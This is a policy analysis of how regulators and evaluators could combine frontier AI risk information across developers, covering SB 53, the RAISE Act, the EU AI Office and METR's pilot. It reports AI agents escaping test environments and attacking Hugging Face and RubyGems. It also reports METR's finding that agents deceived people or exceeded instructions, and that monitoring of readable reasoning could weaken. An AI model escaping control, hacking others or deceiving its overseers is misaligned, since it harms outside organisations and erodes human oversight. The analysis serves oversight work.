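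Companies may also treat a limit as permission to take on risk up to that level. In the example with equal shares and no trading, A and B would have to cut their risk to 20 each while C and D stayed at 15 and 10, so the total would fall to 65. Trading would lower costs but let the total rise back to 80. *CENTRY* describes a related problem within a single AI system, where unused budget in one component can offset an excess in another. One solution comes from the UK's nuclear rules, which require operators to make any reasonable improvement even when they are below the upper limit. A government could also lower the limit over time, as the EU did with its carbon cap after issuing too many permits at first.

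A total limit is harder to apply to developers abroad. Even if the FAA adopted new rules on falling satellites, its authority would not cover satellites that foreign companies launch from other countries. An AI budget could subtract foreign developers' estimated risk before dividing the rest. If that risk were 30 in a million, the four domestic developers would share 50 instead of 80 and get 12.5 each. If it were above 100, the domestic developers would get no allowance, and the total would exceed the limit even if they stopped work.

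The AI Futures Project would therefore set the US limit at the level the country could achieve alone, and adjust it in response to China's actions. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped, partly because Chinese developers learn from American models. That would give the US some time to slow down, though probably not enough for a permanent limit.

The most basic objection is that some harms should have no risk budget at all. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a view, drawn from the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, that some risks should be prohibited rather than managed. Raman and colleagues likewise hold that no benefit could justify accepting an intolerable risk. The AI Futures Project's own example would allow each company a 1 in 100 chance per month of permanently disempowering humanity, a limit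 it acknowledges is "enormously high."

However, prohibiting an act doesn't reduce the chance of it to zero. Countries can ban biological weapons and still need to know how likely someone is to use one. An AI regulator could forbid a company from releasing a model that gives substantial help with such weapons, even if the company had allowance left. It could then record in the account whatever risk remained despite the ban. It could also keep separate limits for different levels of harm, so that a developer couldn't use a reduction in the risk of costly cyberattacks to justify a higher risk of human extinction. Any development that carried some risk of extinction would still need a limit above zero, so rejecting every such limit in effect means asking for that development to stop.

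## What California and other US reporting laws let governments combine

An aggregate account needs information that developers have mostly been free to keep private. California began to require some of it on January 1, 2026, when SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. Developers must now send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) both reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. OES must publish aggregated information about the incidents, but the law doesn't require it to estimate the total risk.

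### Who has to file

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sorts companies by computing power and revenue. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

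Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report with each new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the transparency report, and send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

The law requires frontier developers of any size to report incidents, although CalMatters, a California news organization, described it as targeting only companies with $500 million in annual revenue. The civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation do apply only to these large developers, so a smaller one faces no such penalty for failing to report. The law encourages, but does not require, reports about models below the computing threshold.

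### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, with no meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition leaves out harms that build up gradually, and probably also cyberattacks in which a person closely directs the model.

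The phrase "materially contribute" avoids the gap in Anthropic's original definition, because a model that an attacker uses has contributed even if interchangeable models were available. The statute excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't ignore a risk just because a competitor's model gives the same answers. For this kind of risk, the baseline is closer to a world without AI than to a world with competitors' models.

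A critical safety incident can take four forms:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behavior don't count.

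Only the last can happen without anyone being hurt or property being damaged.

### From the developer to the state

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than OES. Both deadlines start at discovery, so an incident that nobody notices goes unreported.

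The statute requires the reporting form to cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers can amend a report later. The portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* accepts incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence, and members of the public can also report incidents.

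California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. It may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The filings are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's page for tracking this report to lawmakers, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists the first as due that day. CalMatters points out that readers won't learn which models were involved.

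The internal-use summaries may be more useful for an aggregate account. Large developers must send them to OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, so OES should end up with risk assessments from all of them. But SB 53 doesn't require OES to compare the summaries, and its provisions on passing reports to other bodies and on the annual report don't mention them. If another body kept the account, it would probably need clearer legal authority to get the summaries.

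### Serious incidents below the threshold

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of these events triggered California's law. The state itself said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

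Three of the four categories clearly didn't fit, since there were no reported injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. The fourth is more arguable because the agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it also requires deception of the developer and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Many more incidents may have gone unreported. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. An account based on SB 53 reports could have missed all of these incidents. The suit, brought under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*), so even a state with subpoena power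 may not get information quickly.

Near misses can supply evidence that catastrophes are too rare to provide, and they can reveal weaknesses that developers share. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. If similar flaws in test environments led to several of these incidents, the account should record a possible common cause.

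However, a count of near misses partly measures how hard each company looks. If developers A and B each have 100 escapes in a year, but A detects 80 and B detects 10, A would appear eight times as dangerous. This problem could be large. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. An account would need to record how each developer monitors its models as well as what it finds.

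OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025 but has since asked California to widen it. The change would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack, but not an escape that stayed within the developer's own systems. One expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) thought the change might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering its competitors.

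In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The resulting recommendations, which came out on November 18 and are not yet law, would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

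Writing a broader definition may be difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that "reportable incident" still has no settled definition four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. A definition that is too broad could also make important reports hard to find among trivial ones.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, defends the law as a first step. AI changes so quickly that early rules may be wrong, but waiting may leave the public exposed. The law is therefore meant to produce evidence for later policy. Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

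### What the filings could add to an account

| Part of an account | What SB 53 requires | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Date, description, link to internal use | Other models involved; a shared event number |
| Probabilities | Summaries of large developers' own assessments | Any duty to give a number |
| Exposure | Each model's intended uses | Numbers of users, requests or internal agents |
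| Near misses | Some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Most escapes and all blocked attacks |
| Small developers | Incident reports and basic transparency reports if they train a frontier model | Risk assessments; any required report from developers below the computing threshold |
| Method | Each large developer's own framework | A common baseline, period and severity scale |

Incident counts can't replace the missing probabilities. If catastrophes happened independently at an average rate of three a year, the chance of a year without any would be e⁻³, or about 5 percent. So even if every catastrophe were reported, one year without any would be strong evidence only against rates of about three a year or more. Ruling out a rate of one per 100 years with the same confidence would take about 300 years without a catastrophe.

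The internal-use summaries could help if they contained numbers, but a developer can apparently comply by summarizing an assessment that describes the risk only as "very low." OES could ask developers for voluntary estimates covering the same event and period, but the statute doesn't explicitly authorize it to require them.

### One attack, three reports

Suppose an attacker uses models from developers A, B and C at different stages of a chemical attack that seriously injures 60 people on December 10, 2027. Each model gives expert-level help. A discovers its model's role on December 12 and reports it that week. B finds out on January 5 and C on February 1, and both file within the 15-day deadline. OES receives three reports of the same attack. The attack could also appear in two annual reports, because each covers the incidents reviewed since the previous one.

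Now compare this with three separate attacks, each using one model and injuring 60 people.

| | One attacker, three models | Three attackers, one model each |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 3 | 3 |
| Injuries added across reports | 180 | 180 |
| Actual attacks | 1 | 3 |
| Actual injuries | 60 | 180 |

Without matching, the two cases look identical. OES could match the reports by date, place and description, because it sees them before they are anonymized. But the developers might describe the same event differently. For example, A might give the date of the attack and B the date when the attacker used its model. Outside readers would have little chance of correcting a missed match from anonymized totals. OES should therefore give each event a number, attach every related report to it, and publish the number of both reports and events.

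The same attack could also produce no reports. If the attacker combined modest help from several models, each developer might conclude that its own model had not provided expert-level assistance. With no reports to match, OES would have to start from the attack itself and ask every developer whether the attacker had used its models.

Even a correct count of events can't show whether safeguards have improved unless it is compared with how much the models are used. If OES finds four events in one year and six in the next while use of frontier models triples, the number of events has risen by half, but the rate per unit of use has fallen by half. Emergency planners still need the total number of events.

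Comparisons between developers have the same problem. If A has 60 percent of all use and three events, and D has 5 percent of use and one event, D's rate is four times as high as A's. This is weak evidence that D is more dangerous, because even if D's true rate equaled A's observed rate, D would have about a 22 percent chance of at least one event. The keeper would need several years of data, or data on less serious incidents, to tell whether D's true rate is higher.

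Incident counts can also rise because more companies start reporting. According to CalMatters, a Stanford group found that only three of the 13 companies it studied regularly reported incidents. An increase in the first few years of SB 53 could therefore reflect better compliance rather than greater danger.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California and requires identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. That would make it easier to match reports of the same event. But developers may have to file in both states, so adding the two states' counts would create more duplicates.

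The law also creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to receive reports and oversee developers. When Hochul signed the original bill, her administration said the office would assess large developers and publish annual reports. It also said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident. If the office assesses risk itself, it will come closer to keeping an aggregate account than OES, whose main duty is to review what it receives.

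The New York office can also adopt rules to implement the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. SB 53 gives OES the much narrower power to decide which federal reporting rules it will accept in place of its own. New York might therefore be able to require a common reporting form that lists a shared event number, the other models involved and some measure of use. It is less clear whether the office could require a probability for every risk, since the act leaves each developer to design its own framework.

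Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three states' laws, says they all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the three states automatically sees what the others receive. California may share its incident reports with the federal government, but doesn't have to.

### Federal bills

Congress could replace the state systems with a national one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. A document from Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft keeps California's revenue threshold and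 its limits of 50 people and $1 billion, but raises the maximum penalty to $1 million per day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would stop states from responding to new harms. Industry and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

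Senate negotiators were working on a stronger proposal in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law by mid-November, when Newsom's office still described the federal approach as mostly voluntary.

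A single federal collector would make an aggregate account easier to build, because it could match reports from the whole country and ask every developer the same questions. But overriding the state laws before such a collector was ready would leave a gap in the data. The Institute for Security and Technology made a similar criticism of one proposed federal framework, which it said "relies on measurement and definitions that do not exist." Under that framework, a federal AI testing center would develop the methods later, together with the companies it was measuring.

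California could lose reports even if Congress never overrides its law. SB 53 lets OES accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to California's, even if that rule doesn't send reports to the state. The law firm Davis Polk describes a similar power for the New York office. If several developers chose the federal route, California's count would fall even if the number of incidents didn't. OES should state how many developers each annual count covers, and get the federal reports before comparing years.

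## What the EU AI Office can collect and combine

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives much fuller information than California does. Under the EU AI Act and a voluntary code of practice, developers send it their safety frameworks, a detailed risk report on each of their most advanced models, and reports of serious incidents. It can also demand documents and test models itself. Neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to combine this material into an estimate of total risk, but neither forbids it from doing so for its own use.

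### Which models and which risks

The Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk." Systemic risks are those that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. The term does not refer to the risk from the AI industry as a whole.

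The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules but not California's. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have duties under the EU's rules. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

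Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every company that signs must assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An account of risk across developers can therefore use the same four headings for every signatory, whereas developers' own frameworks may leave one out.

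Most of the relevant companies have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that has not signed must still meet the Act's requirements but can choose how, so its reports may not follow the code's rules on content and deadlines.

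### What companies send

A developer that has signed the code must give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. It must also submit a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market, though it can take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim version and the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. It must generally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

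The report has to include the developer's estimate of the probability and severity of each systemic risk, its test results, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards. It also covers how people use the model and how the developer intends to develop it over the next six months. This would fill most of a register entry. However, the developer can give its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate." The chapter also accepts a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros. If every developer used that format, the AI Office could start adding up their estimates.

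The developer must decide whether its own model's "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each risk separately. It must also tell the AI Office about anything in its work that materially changes the "systemic risk landscape," such as a technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites. This second requirement is the closest the chapter comes to industry-wide reporting, although each company describes only the changes that its own model brings.

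Incident reports have separate deadlines, which depend on the harm.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |

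The reporting period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must analyze the root cause and describe any related patterns, including data on near misses. A single death qualifies, so the AI Office should hear about many incidents that fall below California's thresholds.

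The number of reports would still be a poor measure of the number of incidents, because a developer may put several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period. Suppose company A has nine similar breaches in a week and files one report, while company B has two unrelated breaches and files two. A count of reports would make B look twice as dangerous as A. The AI Office would need to count the incidents inside each report.

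### Powers to ask, test and warn

The AI Office's formal powers could fill gaps in what companies send. In each case, the Act is silent on combining information across companies.

| Power | Usual subject | How it could support a total |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | One company's compliance | The AI Office can send many companies the same questions |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | One model | The AI Office can run the same tests on many models |
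| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | One model that may pose a risk at EU level | The panel can compare models before it issues an alert |

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence that begins with requests for information. Companies that answer incompletely or misleadingly face fines. The AI Office could ask every developer for the probability of the same event over the same year, which would solve much of the problem of comparing their estimates. But under Article 91, additional questions must relate to whether the company complies with the Act, so a developer might refuse to answer one that served only to calculate an industry total. The AI Office could reply that it can't judge whether one company's estimate is sound without seeing how rival developers assessed the same danger.

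Evaluations have a firmer legal basis for this purpose, because Article 92 allows the AI Office to investigate systemic risks at EU level as well as individual providers' compliance. Running the same tests on different models would give the Office comparable evidence about their capabilities, but it would not show how many attackers exist or how often they try, which the formula for misuse also requires.

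The scientific panel, made up of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Act describes an alert as concerning one model. If two models were dangerous only in combination, the panel could issue an alert about each and explain the connection, but nothing requires it to look for such connections.

Under the code, an aggregate finding can affect companies because developers must take into account relevant information from the AI Office and the panel when they identify a model's risks. If the AI Office told developers that three companies' models together covered every stage of an attack, each developer would have to consider this in its next assessment.

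### The first months of enforcement

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028 through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on schedule, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models, which may reveal incidents that developers leave out of their reports.

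On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies. Some concerned safety and security, and others copyright and transparency. The answers could be a useful start for an account of risk across developers, but the Commission sought them to check compliance.

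The AI Office later sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into other organizations' systems. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had already volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

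These questions are close to those needed for an account of near misses, because two rival developers have to answer the same ones. If the AI Office asked every developer these questions once a year, it could see whether the same weakness kept appearing at different companies. It would also have to ask how each company looks for breaches.

The closest thing to an overview across companies was a "stocktaking" of AI developments that the AI Office discussed with two of its advisory bodies in November. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) lists the stocktaking's subjects as capabilities, incidents, industrial uses and the automation of AI research. The AI Board represents the EU's member states, so governments have at least begun to discuss these developments together. The Commission's summary includes no estimate of total risk.

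The Commission has the power to act on such an estimate. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its global annual turnover, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But it prefers to start with technical discussions with the company and use its formal powers only if these fail. Companies may answer more frankly in such discussions, but the AI Office could also end up with different information about each developer.

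### Incidents during testing

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but experts disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act covered this attack but may not cover future ones. Hennis (2026), a consultant, doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act covered even this one. Part of the dispute is about an exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this exemption puts such tests out of the AI Office's reach.

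If they are right, an account could lose much of its evidence about loss of control, because the known escapes mostly happened during tests. The code is broader because its signatories promise to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development. But the code is a way of complying with the Act, so it's unclear whether the AI Office could enforce a promise that went further than the Act.

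It is also unclear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed no formal incident report about RubyGems or a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised message board. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

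If companies interpret the reporting duty differently, their counts can't be compared. The Commission warned developers in September to take reporting seriously, but publishing examples of events that do and don't qualify would do more to make their reports consistent.

### Comparisons with similar models

The code lets a developer skip outside testing and some of the regular updates to its report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in behavior or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

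This rule is better for an account than the comparisons with competitors described earlier. A developer must know the reference model well, and the code assumes this only for the developer's own models and for models on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the trained parameters. Developers usually lack that information about a rival's closed model. The reference model must also have passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. A newer model therefore can't become a reference without a full assessment of its own, which makes small increases in risk less likely to accumulate unnoticed.

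Under the rule, each model is still assessed separately. Suppose a reference model carries a 0.2 percent risk per year of enabling a serious cyberattack, and its developer releases three more models with the same scores and safeguards. All three could qualify as similarly safe. If they only draw users away from the first model, the total risk stays near 0.2 percent, but if each brings in as many new users and attackers as the first has, the total rises to about 0.8 percent. The test for similarity does not include the number of users, so the AI Office would have to get that number from elsewhere in the reports.

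If the AI Office finds that a reference model was more dangerous than its developer thought, the estimates for every model compared with it may be wrong too. Developers that relied on that reference then have up to six months to find another or carry out the assessments they skipped. An account should record which reference each estimate relies on, so that its keeper can mark all the affected entries at once.

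A separate exemption frees a developer from the code's security rules for any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is reasonable with respect to theft, since a thief could download a more capable model. But the exemption does not address the risk that the open-weight model itself poses.

The code doesn't expressly stop a developer from arguing that its model is acceptable because competitors already offer the same capabilities. Developers define their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office, so the Office could ask any developer that makes this argument for a second risk estimate, measured from a fixed baseline.

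### One incident reported twice

Suppose an agent running on developer D's model ignores its operator's instructions and breaks into two hospitals' networks on March 1, 2028. It disables infusion pumps for several hours, injuring three patients in Lyon and two in San Diego. D learns on March 6 that its model was involved. D has signed the EU code, and the model is above both computing thresholds.

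| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services (OES) |
| Why the incident qualifies | Serious cybersecurity breach; serious harm to health | Loss of control that causes bodily injury |
| First report due | March 11 | March 21 |
| Later reports | Every four weeks, then a final report | None required, but D may amend the first |
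| Main contents | Dates, victims, chain of events, model, response, later the root cause | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use |

The deadlines could be shorter. If the disruption to the hospitals counted as serious and irreversible, D would have to report to the AI Office by March 8. If patients were still in danger when D learned of the incident, California would require D to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

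Adding the two governments' figures would count the incident twice, and possibly its five injuries too. The two reports might be hard to match afterward because the California description could be brief.

A common identifier would solve this. The AI Office could assign the incident a number on March 11, and D could include it in the California report ten days later. This is probably easier than having the two authorities exchange reports, since SB 53 does not expressly let OES share them with foreign regulators. If the agent had also used developer E's model, E would need the same number, so the authorities would have to check new reports against earlier ones. They should probably keep the numbers confidential and publish only the count of matched incidents, because if a number appeared next to D's name in Europe, readers could use it to identify D in California's anonymized data.

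Even with a perfect identifier, the EU and California totals would differ because the EU defines reportable incidents more broadly. If the agent had broken into the hospitals without hurting anyone, D would still have to report a serious breach to the AI Office, but probably nothing to California. A combined account would need to record which law each report came under, so that readers didn't mistake a higher EU count for greater danger.

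### Common incident formats

A shared form would make reports easier to compare. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. It has 29 criteria and lets countries adapt their responses to their own laws. Neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires developers to use it. A much shorter set of common questions might be easier to adopt. It could cover the incident's number, date and place, the models involved, and the harm, and each government could add its own questions.

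Demand for international reporting has grown since the summer's incidents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, warns in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that a local failure could spread across organizations and borders. The panel suggests adapting incident reporting practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, but doubts they will be enough for more capable agents.

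The EU has also backed an initiative by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes international regulation, but the body could assign incident numbers and maintain the common form without regulating anyone. Many of the leading developers are American, so unless they took part voluntarily or US law required them to, the body would depend largely on what they report to Europe.

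## Assessments across companies by independent evaluators and industry bodies

Unlike California and the EU, independent evaluators and industry bodies can't compel developers to disclose information and have to ask for it. But they can work across borders and change their questions as the technology changes. METR has made the most direct attempt so far at an industry-wide assessment.

In November 2025, METR set a goal of regularly assessing whether the frontier AI industry "in aggregate" posed a significant near-term risk of loss of control. It planned to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results in public reports. Company-wide assessments suit an aggregate account because a company may use several models internally, including some it never releases, and monitor them all with the same system.

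### How the pilot worked

METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the pilot, describes the preparation in a personal essay, *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). METR first worked out the argument it wanted to make about risk, then wrote a questionnaire to get the evidence for each part. Every question needed an obvious connection to misalignment. Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers before METR received them.

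Each company also gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). The questionnaire covered what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which came out in May.

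The companies could not veto that report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made only minor edits in response. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. In October, Anthropic still had the right to veto a METR review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, although it removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

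### What METR found

The pilot examined the risk of a "rogue deployment," a group of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents that companies used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start one.

METR judged the means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. When progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding an existing program, agents completed software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks. They did much worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

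The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

As for opportunity, the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behavior but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its systems and found several weaknesses, though METR concluded that these would be very hard for current models to exploit.

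METR judged that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running if the company made stopping it a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Two months after publication, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently without the company's knowledge. The attack is consistent with METR's judgment that small rogue deployments were plausible, but it is weak evidence that METR estimated the risk well. METR gave no probability, so a year without any rogue deployments would have been almost as consistent with its judgment.

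### How far the result is an aggregate

METR judged a class of agents at four companies and did not add up four risks. The positive and negative parts of its judgment combine in different ways.

The negative part is easy to combine. If no agent at any of the four companies could keep a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to stop it, the total risk of that event is close to zero for the period, and would be even with forty such companies. The positive part is harder to use because "plausibly," like Anthropic's "very low," has no numerical limits. If "plausibly" meant a 1 percent yearly chance per company and the four risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one small rogue deployment would be about 4 percent. If it meant 30 percent, the chance would be about 76 percent.

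METR could also see shared causes of risk that no single company could see. All four companies told METR that they did not use architectures in which models reason in a form people can't read. Readable reasoning therefore helped with monitoring at every company in the pilot, and monitoring could weaken at all four if they adopted a new training method that made this reasoning unreadable or misleading. An aggregate account should list this as a possible common-cause failure.

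The pilot left out misuse by outsiders, harm from open-weight models after release, and every developer other than the four. It is also hard for readers to check how METR moved from company findings to an industry finding, because the company reports are private and METR tried not to invite comparisons between companies in the public report. Before the results could be entered in an account of risk across developers, METR would need to define one event, give a yearly range for each company, at least in confidence, and estimate how much of the risk the companies share.

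### The limits METR states

METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. Any company could withdraw silently at any time before approving the release of its information, which could badly distort a total. Suppose five companies join an exercise that adds up their risk, four with a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and one with a risk of 2 percent. Their combined risk is about 2.4 percent. If the fifth company sees its private report and leaves, the published figure falls to 0.4 percent, and readers never learn that it took part. METR could prevent this by announcing the participants at the start, though some companies might then refuse to join.

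Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that this judgment was subjective. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR states that, apart from the exceptions it marked, nothing important to its conclusions was missing, but readers cannot check this.

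The secrecy affected the analysis as well as the publication. Cotra recalls that for months only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. New considerations came up once more people could discuss it. The fixed questionnaire also limited the analysis, because METR could ask about dangers it already suspected but had little room to discover others. For example, it could not ask a company to describe its whole training process in detail.

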